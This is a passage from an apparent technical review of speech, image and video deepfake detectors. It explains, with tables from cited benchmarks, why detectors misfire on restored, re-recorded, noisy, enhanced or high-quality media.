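Vocoders also allow a tighter comparison, because they can rebuild an existing recording with the same words, voice and room. *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild* (Garg, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ShiftySpeech, a benchmark made by putting recordings from many sources through 12 vocoders. Garg and colleagues trained seven detectors, each on the output of one vocoder, using AASIST's classifier on top of a large pretrained speech model. Averaged over detectors and sources, the error rate was 7% for Parallel WaveGAN, a vocoder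 from 2020, and 35% for BigVGAN, from 2022. Most of the later vocoders were harder to detect, which the paper attributes to better sound.

None of these detectors inverted. The highest of the 504 error rates in their published tables for the six main sources is 49%. Detection falls towards chance but not below it, as with the reconstruction-based image detectors described earlier. This makes sense because the synthetic clips differ from the genuine ones only in the vocoder's processing. They keep the noise and room sound of the original recordings, so they are unlikely to be cleaner.

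Garg and colleagues also found that including poor generators in the training data can make a detector less accurate. A detector trained only on HiFi-GAN, one of the better vocoders, had an average error rate of 9.1% across these sources. Detectors trained on a mixture of six vocoders had error rates of 13.6% to 14.8%, even when the mixture included HiFi-GAN. Garg and colleagues suspect that a detector trained without the older, worse systems can't learn shortcuts specific to them. This resembles the idea that detectors learn to recognise bad synthesis, although the researchers did not identify which shortcuts were involved.

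### Changing the human recordings

*AUDETER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the genuine recordings can affect the results of these comparisons as much as the clones do. This large dataset contains synthetic versions of four collections of human speech: celebrity recordings, crowdsourced readings, speeches in the US Congress, and audiobooks. Every genuine clip has a counterpart from each of 21 synthesis systems, so researchers can change the human source and keep the same generators.

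AASIST as released had an average error rate of 51.9% on this dataset. Wang and colleagues also plotted the scores of a larger detector trained on ASVspoof data, and many genuine clips were among those it rated most likely to be fake. They don't give a false-alarm rate.

In the more informative experiment, Wang and colleagues trained new detectors on crowdsourced human speech and the output of one synthesis system. They then tested the detectors on a range of text-to-speech systems, first with other crowdsourced recordings as the genuine speech and then with Congress recordings.

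| Synthesis system used in training | Error rate, crowdsourced speech | Error rate, Congress speech |
|---|---|---|
| Fish-Speech | 9.7% | 51.0% |
| SparkTTS | 10.0% | 48.2% |
| VITS | 11.1% | 45.5% |
| F5-TTS | 15.5% | 66.0% |
| XTTS | 17.8% | 66.9% |

Two of these detectors clearly inverted when the source of human speech changed, even though the generators stayed the same. The scripts changed too, but in a separate comparison new text made little difference. The detectors seem to have partly learned what crowdsourced recordings sound like. Recordings from Congress sound different, and some synthetic clips were closer to the human speech in the training set than the Congress recordings were.

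The same explanation fits AASIST better than audio quality alone does. AASIST was trained on one narrow kind of human speech, recorded in good conditions. A clean clone resembles that speech more than a genuine radio transmission does, so the transmission gets the worse score. A detector trained on noisy human speech might give noisy audio the better score, which could explain why noise has opposite effects on different detectors. This is still an inference, since nobody has retrained AASIST on genuine radio speech and repeated Baroudi and colleagues' test.

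If this is right, a developer can't use results from one collection of human speech to predict how a detector will do on another. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz, 2025) applies cross-testing, a method that Kwok and colleagues devised for this problem. It pairs each generator with several collections of human speech and computes a separate error rate for each pair. A single pooled error rate mostly reflects the most common kind of speech in the test set, usually clean reading.

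Berisha and colleagues paired more than 160 sets of synthetic speech, released between 2019 and 2024, with nine human collections. They used the strongest of Kwok's three detectors, averaged the error rates within each kind of human speech, and then averaged over the generators released in each year. Error rates were low for generators from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022, and much higher for 2024. They were also higher when the human speech came from meetings, interviews and social media clips than when it was read aloud. Berisha and colleagues attribute the rise after 2022 to newer systems that no longer leave the old artefacts. That is plausible, but release year is a rough proxy for quality. Generators from 2024 also differ in architecture and come from different datasets, and the study has no quality measure that could separate these factors.

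### Larger and more recent detectors

AASIST is a small network trained on seven-year-old data, so its failures may reveal little about the best current detectors. *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tests a much larger commercial detector, without adjustment, on ten public benchmarks. On the five whose fakes are wholly synthetic, it caught 99.6% of 4.8 million fakes. Four of these also contain genuine speech, and its false-alarm rate on them was between 0.2% and 1.9%. On another benchmark, built from 11 recent voice-cloning systems, it caught 99.8% of the unprocessed clones and flagged 0.06% of the genuine recordings. Those systems include F5-TTS, whose clones AASIST mostly missed, and MaskGCT, on which AASIST inverted.

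These are the developer's own figures on public benchmarks, which makes them easier to check than results on a private test set but also means that the training data could have included similar material. ARCAS has some outside support, ranking first of 28 systems with 99.93% accuracy on a leaderboard that the company Podonos runs with private labels.

Recent detectors can also fail. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* includes nine open-source detectors, some of them trained on newer data such as ASVspoof 5. Their accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 62.9% on a test set in which half the clips were fake. One flagged every clip as fake, and three missed more than 90% of the fakes. Some of these failures could come from misplaced thresholds rather than poor ranking of the clips, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which.

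More varied training data seems to help. When Wang and colleagues trained a detector with an AASIST classifier on crowdsourced speech and synthetic counterparts of it, the detector's error rate on In-the-Wild, the collection of clips of public figures, was 23.7%. Adding the Congress recordings and their counterparts lowered it to 5.1%. This made the training set larger as well as more varied, so the human recordings may not account for all of the improvement. Their best detector, trained with random audio distortions, had an error rate of 1.9%.

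Berisha and colleagues doubt that this approach can keep up. Every new microphone, codec, language or speaking style combines with all the others, so the number of conditions grows faster than anyone can collect data, and an attacker needs only one that the developers missed. They add that some error is unavoidable once real and synthetic speech overlap. The ARCAS results suggest that this unavoidable error is currently very low for complete, unprocessed synthetic files. But ARCAS caught only 79% of fakes collected from social media and did much worse on clips re-recorded through a loudspeaker, which supports the concern about the range of conditions.

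ARCAS still wrongly flagged 690 genuine clips in the part of ShiftySpeech that Selvarajan and colleagues tested, and 646 of them came from YouTube, the noisiest and most heavily compressed source. It flagged about 4% of the YouTube recordings but almost none of the other genuine speech.

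## Cleaned and re-recorded speech

Researchers have mostly found that detectors flag genuine recordings more often after they are cleaned up, and catch synthetic ones less often after they are roughened. We would expect the opposite if detectors took clean sound as a sign of a human speaker.

### Restored and converted voices

In *What Counts as Real?* (2026), Bokkahalli Satish, Lameris and colleagues began with 2,575 pairs of utterances. Each pair has a genuine audiobook reading and a synthetic version of the same words in the same reader's voice, made by one of ten recent text-to-speech systems. They processed both utterances in each pair in two ways that also have honest uses. The first was speech restoration with Sidon, a system that analyses a recording with a pretrained speech model and generates a cleaner waveform from the result. The second was voice-quality conversion, which keeps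 the speaker and the words but makes the voice breathy or creaky, for instance to make it more expressive.

DF-Arena 1B, a large open detector, accepted all the unprocessed readings but flagged 87% of them after restoration. Its overall accuracy was 57%, so it evidently flagged nearly all the restored synthetic clips too. The equal error rate on restored speech was 28%, which means the detector still tended to score synthetic clips as more likely fake than human ones, and much of the error came from its threshold. On a test set that mixed converted and unprocessed clips, the error rate was 51% for nine of the ten text-to-speech systems, no better than guessing. Some of that error may come from fakes the detector would have missed anyway.

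To see what processing does inside a detector, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues looked at embeddings, the lists of numbers with which pretrained speech models represent a clip. They computed the average shift that voice conversion causes,

Δ = average of [E(converted clip) − E(original clip)],

once for genuine clips and once for synthetic ones, and took the cosine of the angle between the two shifts. A cosine near 1 means that conversion moves both kinds of speech in the same direction. It was high for two of the three models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, and variable for the third, Whisper. Restoration likewise shifted two acoustic measures of vocal-fold vibration by about the same amount in genuine and synthetic speech. A shared shift of this kind can carry both classes over the threshold together, which fits the result for restored speech. Averages can hide clips that moved differently, as the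 paper acknowledges.

### The four-class scheme

A detector with two labels has no separate label for processed human speech, so Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues retrained DF-Arena with four: unprocessed human, processed human, unprocessed synthetic and processed synthetic. For comparison, they also retrained it on the same clips with the usual two labels. They trained all these versions on the audiobook pairs and ASVspoof 5. The table gives false-alarm rates on genuine speech.

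| Processed speech in the added training data | Labels | Unprocessed ASVspoof 5 clips flagged | Restored readings flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (detector as released) | Two | 30% | 87% |
| Converted | Two | 27% | 91% |
| Converted | Four | 5% | 91% |
| Converted and restored | Two | 27% | 20% |
| Converted and restored | Four | 20% | 18% |

The four-class version does much better on ordinary genuine clips when the training data contains no restored speech, but most of its advantage disappears once restored speech is included. On restored readings, the labels make almost no difference. Performance there depends on whether the detector was trained on restored speech, so the scheme offers little protection against kinds of processing missing from the training data.

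The four-class version mistook unprocessed speech for processed speech, or the reverse, in only two of 8,000 test clips from ASVspoof 5. Yet it labelled 683 of 2,000 converted human clips as converted fakes, and 229 of 2,000 converted fakes as converted human speech. It therefore detects processing almost perfectly but is much less reliable at telling whether the converted speech was originally human or fake. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues value the scheme mainly because it makes this failure measurable. Even the processing label becomes unreliable when only part of a recording is converted, and its equal error rate was still about 28% when half of the recording was converted.

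Their retraining also produced an inversion. A two-class version trained only on the audiobook pairs flagged every unprocessed genuine clip from ASVspoof 5 and had an equal error rate of 64% on that dataset. A change of human speakers and recording conditions was enough to cause the inversion, as it was for the detectors trained on crowdsourced speech and tested on Congress recordings.

### Re-recorded fakes

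Restoring genuine speech makes it sound better but also makes a detector more likely to flag it. Detectors are also more likely to accept synthetic speech that has been played aloud and recorded again, although this makes it sound worse. Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of re-recording in *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, using a detector that combined Wav2Vec2 and AASIST. Its detection rate for synthetic speech fell by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points, depending on the generator, while its accuracy on genuine speech barely changed, from 98.3% to 97.7%. The overall equal error rate rose from 4.7% to 18.2%, a serious loss but far from an inversion.

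The detector tended to be less accurate on re-recordings that sounded worse. Accuracy correlated moderately with listeners' ratings of the recording conditions (0.42) and with an automatic quality measure (0.51), leaving about three quarters of the variation unexplained. A further test suggests that low quality is not itself the cause. When Müller and colleagues added noise to the original files instead of re-recording them, accuracy on fakes changed by about three points at most, and accuracy on genuine speech didn't change. They conclude that re-recording removes traces of synthesis that detection depends on.

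Detectors trained on other data can fail in the opposite direction. Müller and colleagues warn that training on older collections such as ASVspoof 2019 or In-the-Wild can teach a detector to equate poor sound with fakes, so that it flags all re-recorded speech, real or fake. The version trained on ASVspoof 2019 was only 55% accurate on re-recorded speech, half of which was fake, but its equal error rate was 35%, so much of the failure again comes from where the threshold was set.

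### Noisy speech

Heavy noise also causes false alarms. In *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection*, Sen, Luqman and Chattopadhyay (2025) mixed everyday background noise into clips from ASVspoof 2021 and tested three pretrained speech encoders. They either froze the encoder and trained only a small classifier on its output, or trained the whole network. Detectors with frozen encoders often classified noisy genuine speech as noisy fake speech. The errors clustered at signal-to-noise ratios of 5 dB or less, where the speech has at most about three times the power of the noise. Müller and colleagues used much lighter noise, from 15 to 40 dB, which probably explains why it had so little effect in their test.

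Training the whole network lowered the equal error rate by 10 to 15 points at moderate to heavy noise levels. Sen and colleagues also tried using four labels (clean real, noisy real, clean fake and noisy fake), which reduced the confusion but did not eliminate it.

They suggest that noise may either resemble the artefacts of synthesis or cover them up. If it covers them up, fakes should also pass as genuine, but the paper doesn't report how many errors of each kind there were. The training procedure added noise to genuine and fake speech alike, so the added noise can't have served as a sign of either.

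### Processing history as the common cue

These findings are compatible if detectors learn the processing history of their training clips, but contradict one another if detectors measure quality. Processing history is everything that happened to the sound before it was saved, including the room, the microphone, the compression and any software that rebuilt the waveform. In most training sets, the genuine clips came straight from a microphone and a neural network generated the waveform of the fakes. Restoration also ends with a neural network, so a restored human voice shares its last step with the fakes. A re-recorded fake has passed through a room and a microphone, like genuine speech. Restoration raises quality and re-recording lowers it, which makes it look as if detectors are using good sound as the cue for a fake.

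This account also fits AASIST's false alarms on air-traffic radio and the opposite effects of noise on AASIST2 and RawNet2. When noise was equally common in both training classes, it mainly hides the other cues the detector relies on.

*What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence against a single quality scale. The team trained three detectors on ASVspoof 5, computed which moments of a recording pushed each score up or down, and had three researchers listen to 100 recordings and describe those moments. The AASIST-based detector often treated unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. All three detectors also flagged heavily compressed genuine speech. Sound that is too clean or too damaged can therefore count as synthetic, which makes sense if the detectors are actually comparing recordings with the genuine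 clips in the training set.

Staněk and colleagues then replaced the pauses' features with values close to those of the average genuine pause. The AASIST-based detector now accepted 99.99% of fakes at its old threshold, but its equal error rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1% because the change had shifted genuine and synthetic scores in the same direction.

Neural codecs produce the final waveform in many recent speech generators, but they can also compress and rebuild human speech. Xiao, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *How to Label Resynthesized Audio*, trained two detectors on fakes from codec-based generators and tested them on genuine speech that had passed through one of four codecs. The equal error rate was 16% to 31% for codecs used by a generator in the training data, and 9% to 11% for the one codec that was not. The detectors had learned to recognize marks of particular codecs, which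 also appeared in the rebuilt human speech.

Both treatments that Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used generate a new waveform, so their results can't separate the effect of cleaning speech from the effect of regenerating it. An experiment that filters out noise without rebuilding the voice would help separate the two, but it has yet to be done. The distinction matters in practice because video-call software routinely removes background noise, which *AUDDT* (2025) warns can lead a detector to misclassify real speakers.

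### Whether a processed recording is still genuine

Flagging restored speech as fake is an error only if restored speech counts as genuine, and researchers disagree about whether it does. In *LJ-Spoof*, a large collection built around one speaker's voice, Subramani, Ali and Malik (2026) label human recordings as genuine even after they have passed through a neural codec or vocoder. They argue that detection is meant to catch speech with manipulated content, emotion or voice, and that rebuilding a recording changes none of these. Labelling rebuilt recordings fake would also bias detectors towards the artefacts of decompression.

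Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *CodecFake+*, take the opposite approach and use human speech rebuilt by 31 codec models as fake training data. They do this because many codec-based generators are closed, so researchers can't produce enough fakes from them. Rebuilt human speech carries similar artefacts because it comes out of the same kind of decoder. The earlier *CodecFake* (2024) built its fake class the same way. Chen and colleagues call such speech a proxy and accept that other purposes may justify other labels. They note that ASVspoof 5 applies a neural codec to both genuine and fake clips.

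The proxy works, but it has a drawback. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) compares detectors trained under both conventions. The table gives equal error rates for two of them and for a baseline trained without codec processing. The middle columns show results on Fake-or-Real, a standard collection, before and after both classes were compressed with seven neural codecs.

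| Rebuilt human speech in training | Fake-or-Real, original | Fake-or-Real, compressed | Fakes from codec-based generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled fake | 1.0% | 51.2% | 3.7% |
| Labelled genuine | 2.2% | 9.8% | 31.3% |
| None | 11.4% | 41.9% | 21.8% |

The 51.2% is an average over the seven codecs. The detector inverted on five of them, with error rates above 50% and as high as 65%. The comparison is confounded because the detector in the first row is a much larger model trained on different data. Abdullah and colleagues also infer from these rates that compressed human speech gets flagged, but they don't report false alarms separately.

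Xiao and colleagues isolated the effect of the label by training the same detectors on the same rebuilt speech, called genuine in one run and fake in the next. For the three codecs with a matching generator in the training data, the genuine label lowered the error rate on codec-processed human speech by 7 to 11 points, and the fake label raised it by 5 to 9. More surprisingly, the fake label also raised the average error rate on codec-based fakes, tested against unprocessed human speech, by 1 to 5 points.

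The exception was Mimi, a codec designed mainly for speech generation. When Xiao and colleagues labelled Mimi-processed human speech as genuine, the error rate on fakes from CSM, a generator that uses Mimi, rose by 7 points for one detector and 12 for the other. They conclude that the label should depend on what the codec was designed for. That rule is sensible for codecs meant for compression, but the case for it is weaker for Mimi, because labelling Mimi-processed speech as fake changed the error rate on CSM by only about a point, and labelling it as genuine still gave fewer errors overall.

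Whether re-recorded human speech should count as genuine depends on what the detector is for. Müller and colleagues count it as genuine. *EchoFake* (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) gives it a separate class and treats it as an attack, because a fraudster can play a victim's real voice to a bank's phone system. A journalist checking a leaked recording, however, would want it classed as genuine. *EchoFake* reports that detectors trained on existing datasets average 59.6% accuracy on replayed audio, but part of that shortfall follows from its definition, since a detector that correctly recognises a human voice in a replayed clip is marked wrong.

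Separate labels for source and replay would let both users apply their own rule. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a detector in *ReplayFactor*. It lowered the equal error rate on unfamiliar generators and devices in EchoFake from 11.9% to 3.1%, in a test that still counted replayed human speech as an attack. Identifying the source after replay was harder. On Müller and colleagues' recordings, the detector scored 38 out of 100 for recognising replayed human speech and 40 for replayed fakes, on a measure that penalises both missed clips and false identifications.

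## Enhanced and high-quality images

Restoring genuine speech made a detector more likely to flag it. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) ran a related test on images, but improved the fakes instead. They used two popular face-swapping models, SimSwap and Inswapper, to make more than 500,000 swaps from three collections of genuine photographs. They then enhanced the swaps with GPEN, which sharpens facial features, smooths skin and corrects uneven lighting, and retested six open-source detectors. Pirogov and Artemev work for Sumsub, an identity-verification company that could benefit if free detectors look weak, but they have published their code and data.

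### Enhanced face swaps

The table gives each detector's AUROC over the three collections together. "Shrunk" means that Pirogov and Artemev reduced the swaps to at most 128 pixels, which makes many of them visibly worse.

| Detector | SimSwap: original | Shrunk | Enhanced | Inswapper: original | Shrunk | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| MAT | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
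| M2TR | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| RECCE | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| CADDM | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| SBI | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

FF is the only detector that enhancement inverts overall. It was little better than guessing on the original swaps, and it ranks about 80% of pairs wrongly once the swaps are enhanced. Shrinking the swaps raises its AUROC. FF therefore behaves much like the toy detector that flags poor quality. This is plausible because FF was trained on FaceForensics++, whose fakes come mostly from methods older than 2019 and often have obvious flaws.

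FF's AUROC of 0.20 means that it usually scores an enhanced swap as more genuine than an untouched photograph. If GPEN had only erased the traces of face swapping, the AUROC should have been near 0.5. The inversion is stronger for the everyday pictures in Labeled Faces in the Wild than for the high-resolution celebrity portraits in CelebA-HQ. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, FF's AUROC on enhanced swaps is 0.07 for SimSwap and 0.06 for Inswapper, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 on CelebA-HQ. Some of this difference existed before enhancement.

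The other detectors behave differently from FF. RECCE, which learns to reconstruct genuine faces as well as classify them, does the opposite of FF, improving on enhanced swaps and inverting on shrunken ones. SBI gets worse with either treatment but inverts only on the shrunken swaps. It learns to find signs that two images have been blended, such as a visible boundary or mismatched colours, and shrinking an image probably hides these signs.

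Two more detectors invert on some collections. M2TR's AUROC falls to between 0.41 and 0.48 on the everyday pictures and on FairFace, a demographically balanced collection, but rises from about 0.57 to 0.75 on the celebrity images. On the everyday pictures, MAT's AUROC drops from 0.99 to 0.36 for enhanced SimSwap images and rises to 1.00 for enhanced Inswapper images. MAT's log loss, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, was 0.68 to 0.69 on the original swaps in the collections, about what a detector would get by answering 0.5 every time. Its outputs must therefore be very close together, so a tiny shift can reorder them, and these two AUROC results are weak evidence of how image quality affects detection.

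Pirogov and Artemev describe enhancing the swaps but don't mention enhancing the genuine photographs. The experiment thus resembles the speech tests in which researchers altered one class at test time. Since the genuine photographs stay the same, any change in AUROC must come from the scores of the swaps. The experiment shows that a fraudster with a free enhancer could get past FF, but not how FF would score an enhanced genuine portrait. If enhancement shifted the scores of both classes equally, FF would be back near chance when both were enhanced.

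The experiment also cannot separate better quality from the processing that produced it. GPEN converts a face into a compact code and generates a new face from it, much as speech restoration generates a new waveform. RECCE may have improved because it detected traces of GPEN, in which case it would also flag enhanced genuine portraits. The JPEG test has the same limitation. Compressing only the swaps raised MAT's AUROC on SimSwap from 0.80 to 0.88, and Pirogov and Artemev suggest that the compression itself gave the detector a signal.

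### Attractive images

Most images that detectors process have not been through an enhancer, and their quality varies with the generator, the prompt and luck. In *Are High-Quality AI-Generated Images More Difficult for Models to Detect?*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested images from a set of then-leading text-to-image generators and found that those scoring higher with preference models were usually easier for existing detectors to identify.

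Images made from short prompts tended to get higher preference scores and were easier to detect. A short prompt leaves more of the picture to the generator, which may then default to its usual style. This explanation is a guess, and the pattern may not hold for other generators.

Xiao and colleagues then looked for visual characteristics that could explain both scores. They used clustering to group similar images and regression to estimate how well several characteristics jointly predicted a score. Saturation, contrast and richness of texture together affected both preference and detector accuracy. Their plain-language summary also lists simpler structure. On this account, strong colour and contrast please people and also make the detector more accurate, so an image isn't detectable simply because it is attractive.

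Many detectors examine only part of an image, so Xiao and colleagues also used the regression's predictions to choose which patches to give them. Detection improved across various generators and datasets. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because choosing a different patch changes the detector's input without changing who made the image.

*Secret Lies in Color* (2025) supports part of this explanation. It reports that generated images typically have richer and more vivid colours than real ones, and it bases a detector on the difference. Such a detector treats one kind of polish as evidence that an image was generated, so it is likely to mislabel real photographs more often when the photographer favours strong colours.

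*REALIS* measured this effect for attractiveness in general. It sorted real and generated images into five equal groups by LAION Aesthetics, an automatic rating of visual appeal, and averaged the results of 16 detectors at a threshold of 0.5.

| | Least attractive fifth | Most attractive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images flagged | 41.6% | 55.0% |
| Real images flagged | 8.8% | 16.0% |

The detectors caught more of the attractive generated images, as Xiao and colleagues would predict, but they also flagged nearly twice as many of the attractive real ones. When *REALIS* gave every generator equal weight, the AUROC stayed between 0.76 and 0.77 across all five groups. Attractive images of both kinds got more machine-like scores. With equal numbers of real and generated images, the share of flags that are correct would fall from 83% to 77%. A threshold that varied with the aesthetic rating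 could even out the false alarms, but it wouldn't help the detectors distinguish real images from generated ones.

This may also explain the result of Xiao and colleagues. A detector may catch attractive generated images more often because it separates them better from photographs, or because it gives all attractive images higher scores. Distinguishing the two explanations requires the scores of comparable photographs. The newer images in *REALIS* provide little evidence that colour improves separation. The AUROC was 0.769 for the least colourful fifth, 0.773 for the most colourful, and slightly higher in between. Images with seven or more recognisable objects were somewhat easier to classify than those with at most one (0.804 against 0.767), contrary to what one would expect if simple images were easier. But the number of objects is only a rough measure of structural simplicity.

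### Better generators

Comparing whole generators seems at first to support the expectation that higher-quality images are harder to detect. *REALIS* gave the same prompts to many generators and used three automated preference models to pick the better image in each pair. A generator's win rate is the average share of comparisons it won. *REALIS* assigned stronger generators to the later parts of the dataset and reserved the strongest for a difficult subset called Expert.

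| Part of the dataset | Mean win rate | Mean AUROC of pretrained detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 42.7% | 0.871 |
| Validation | 55.5% | 0.854 |
| Test | 59.3% | 0.836 |
| Expert | 67.8% | 0.716 |

The Expert win rate covers only its seven open-source generators, while the AUROC also includes proprietary ones. Detection still gets harder as the win rate rises.

The construction of Expert shows that little of this comes from the quality of individual images, and that the choice of generator matters far more. Expert was built from a pool on which detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.826. Keeping only images for which real and generated examples were about equally common among images with similar content and visual statistics lowered the AUROC to 0.809. Restricting the pool to the strongest generators then lowered it to 0.723. Keeping only generated images that a vision-language model rated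 at least 8 out of 10 for technical quality, coherence and other properties lowered it only slightly further, to 0.716.

The win rate also does not predict which of the strong generators will be hard to detect. Three of these generators matter most for the comparison.

| Generator | Win rate | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Large-Turbo | 54.0% | 0.93 |
| Kandinsky 5 | 67.9% | 0.61 |
| HiDream-I1-Full | 80.6% | 0.83 |

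HiDream wins most often under all three preference models, yet detectors catch it much more easily than Kandinsky 5. Among the seven open-source Expert generators, average AUROC varies by about 0.31 across generators and 0.05 across content types. *REALIS* concludes that preference-based quality is not a direct proxy for detection difficulty. Training exposure doesn't explain the differences either, since detectors trained on the dataset did about equally well, in the validation and test sets, on generators they had and hadn't seen in training.

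Shi, Lu and colleagues (2025) report the opposite pattern in *MiraGe*, where images from higher-quality generators were harder to detect. Their detector adapts CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, so that real and generated images form separate clusters. They trained it on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on newer generators, including Sora, DALL-E 3 and Infinity. But they compared quality with difficulty of detection for only three generators, which would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six. Newer generators also differ from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in more than quality, and a detector trained on that model may have trouble with them because of those other differences alone.

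Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) concluded from a much larger comparison of video generators that better videos aren't necessarily harder to detect. In *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, they tested 33 detectors on more than 440,000 videos, including output from 31 generators. They converted all the videos to one compression format so that detectors couldn't rely on file format. For one generator, higher aesthetic quality went with harder detection, but for others it went with easier detection.

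In their results, some detectors trained on videos from Open-Sora 2.0, a generator released in March 2025, were clearly inverted, but not on the newest generators. UniFormer, a general video classifier, had an AUROC of 0.32 on Stable Video Diffusion, released in November 2023. NPR, which uses relations between neighbouring pixels, had an AUROC of 0.24 on AnimateDiff-Lightning, released in March 2024. On Wan 2.1, released in February 2025, the ten general video classifiers were weak but not seriously inverted, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.76.

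The same Stable Video Diffusion clips that inverted UniFormer gave an AUROC of 0.98 with X3D, another classifier trained on the same Open-Sora videos, and 0.93 with NPR. A detector that had learned to associate high quality with machines might well invert on older, cruder videos, but a generator's quality can't account for such different results on the same clips. How hard a generator's videos are to detect depends on what the detector has learned and whether the generator matches it.

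### Fidelity, preference and flaws

Some of the disagreement arises because "quality" covers three properties that affect detectors differently: resemblance to real photographs, attractiveness, and freedom from visible mistakes. A dull snapshot with natural lighting looks realistic but has little appeal, while a glowing, perfectly composed sunset may be popular but look unlike any real photograph.

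Fidelity has the most predictable effect. As generated images become more like real ones, the total variation distance between the two distributions shrinks, and so does the best achievable AUROC. Fidelity alone should therefore push a detector's AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it. Aczel and colleagues see detection become harder as fidelity rises in diffusion models trained on small standard datasets. Generated samples of simple images, such as clothing icons or handwritten characters, were nearly indistinguishable from the originals, and classifiers had more trouble with them. More complex or higher-resolution images retained small imperfections and were easier to detect.

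Developers tune image generators towards pictures that people prefer, which can make the output look less like ordinary photographs. A detector trained on recent output can then learn to treat vivid colour or dramatic contrast as a sign of AI generation. The toy detector would instead wrongly pass these generated images as human.

Removing flaws from generated images removes the evidence that some detectors and most people rely on. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura, 2025) collected about 750,000 judgements from 50,444 people on 450 generated and 149 real images. Participants' accuracy depended on the complexity of the scene, the kinds of artefact in the image and whether a person had selected it. Automatic detectors can also struggle with images chosen because they fooled people. *A Sanity Check for AI-generated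 Image Detection* (2024) introduced Chameleon, a test set in which human annotators had mistaken every generated image for a real one. All nine detectors tested on it did much worse than before and misclassified generated images as real.

That could mean anything from a misplaced threshold to an inversion, but *REALIS* later measured AUROC on Chameleon and found large differences between detectors. RINE fell from 0.97 on GenImage, an older benchmark, to 0.51 on Chameleon. FreqNet fell from 0.65 to 0.31 and UFD from 0.80 to 0.43, so both inverted, while DRCT barely changed, from 0.67 to 0.69. Images that convince people can therefore invert some detectors, but Chameleon's images also differ from GenImage's in resolution, content and source, so their realism may not be responsible.

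Automatic scores confirm that a generator can rate high on one of these properties and low on another. Across the generators in *REALIS*, the preference win rate has a rank correlation of 0.92 with a vision-language model's ratings of photorealism but −0.04 with the aesthetic score. The two YOSO-PixArt generators have the highest average aesthetic scores of all 35 but rank 29th and 32nd by win rate. Some generators' rankings also differ between preference models, with Janus-Pro-7B 9th under one and 28th under another. Whether a study finds that quality helps or hurts detection can therefore depend on which score it uses.

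GPEN probably changes all three properties at once, since it removes flaws, smooths faces and may bring a crude swap closer to a real portrait. FF evidently treated some of the resulting features as positive evidence of a genuine photograph. Sundara Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, argue that detectors shouldn't use such evidence, because features associated with real images are often spurious. They train detectors to respond only to artefacts of generation, and report better results on unfamiliar data and processed images. In principle, this should also limit the damage from an enhancer. An enhanced fake could lose its artefacts and score like an ordinary photograph, which would bring the AUROC down to about 0.5, but looking better than a photograph couldn't make it score as more real than one.

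## Image scores that reverse for some generators

A detector that needs no training can't learn a shortcut from a set of bad fakes. Its designers still have to decide whether a high score means real or fake, and the right choice for one generator can be wrong for another. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang tested several such detectors on the same set of images, changing one setting at a time. One score worked well for some generators, but for others it tended to rate real images as more likely to be fake than the generated ones. Which generators caused this reversal depended on a single number that the user picks.

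### The noise test

The score comes from *RIGID* (2024), which judges an image by how much its representation moves when the detector adds noise. First, the detector computes the image's embedding with DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels. Then it adds a small random amount to every pixel and embeds the noisy copy. Finally, it compares the two embeddings:

s(x) = cos(f(x), f(x + ε)), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²).

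Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, and a cosine of 1 means that the noise hasn't changed the embedding's direction. RIGID flags an image if s falls below a threshold, so it assumes that noise changes the embeddings of photographs less than those of generated images. Tsai, Ko and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models* that the vision model represents real images more stably because it has learned their distribution.

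Zhou and Wang took 800 photographs and 700 generated images (100 from each of seven generators) from the older GenImage benchmark. They tried four noise levels (σ). On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, σ = 0.01 shifts a typical pixel by two or three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, and σ = 0.3 shifts it by about 77. The table gives the AUROC for each generator.

| Generator | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 |
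|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| GLIDE | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| ADM | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| VQDM | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Midjourney | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Wukong | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.15 |

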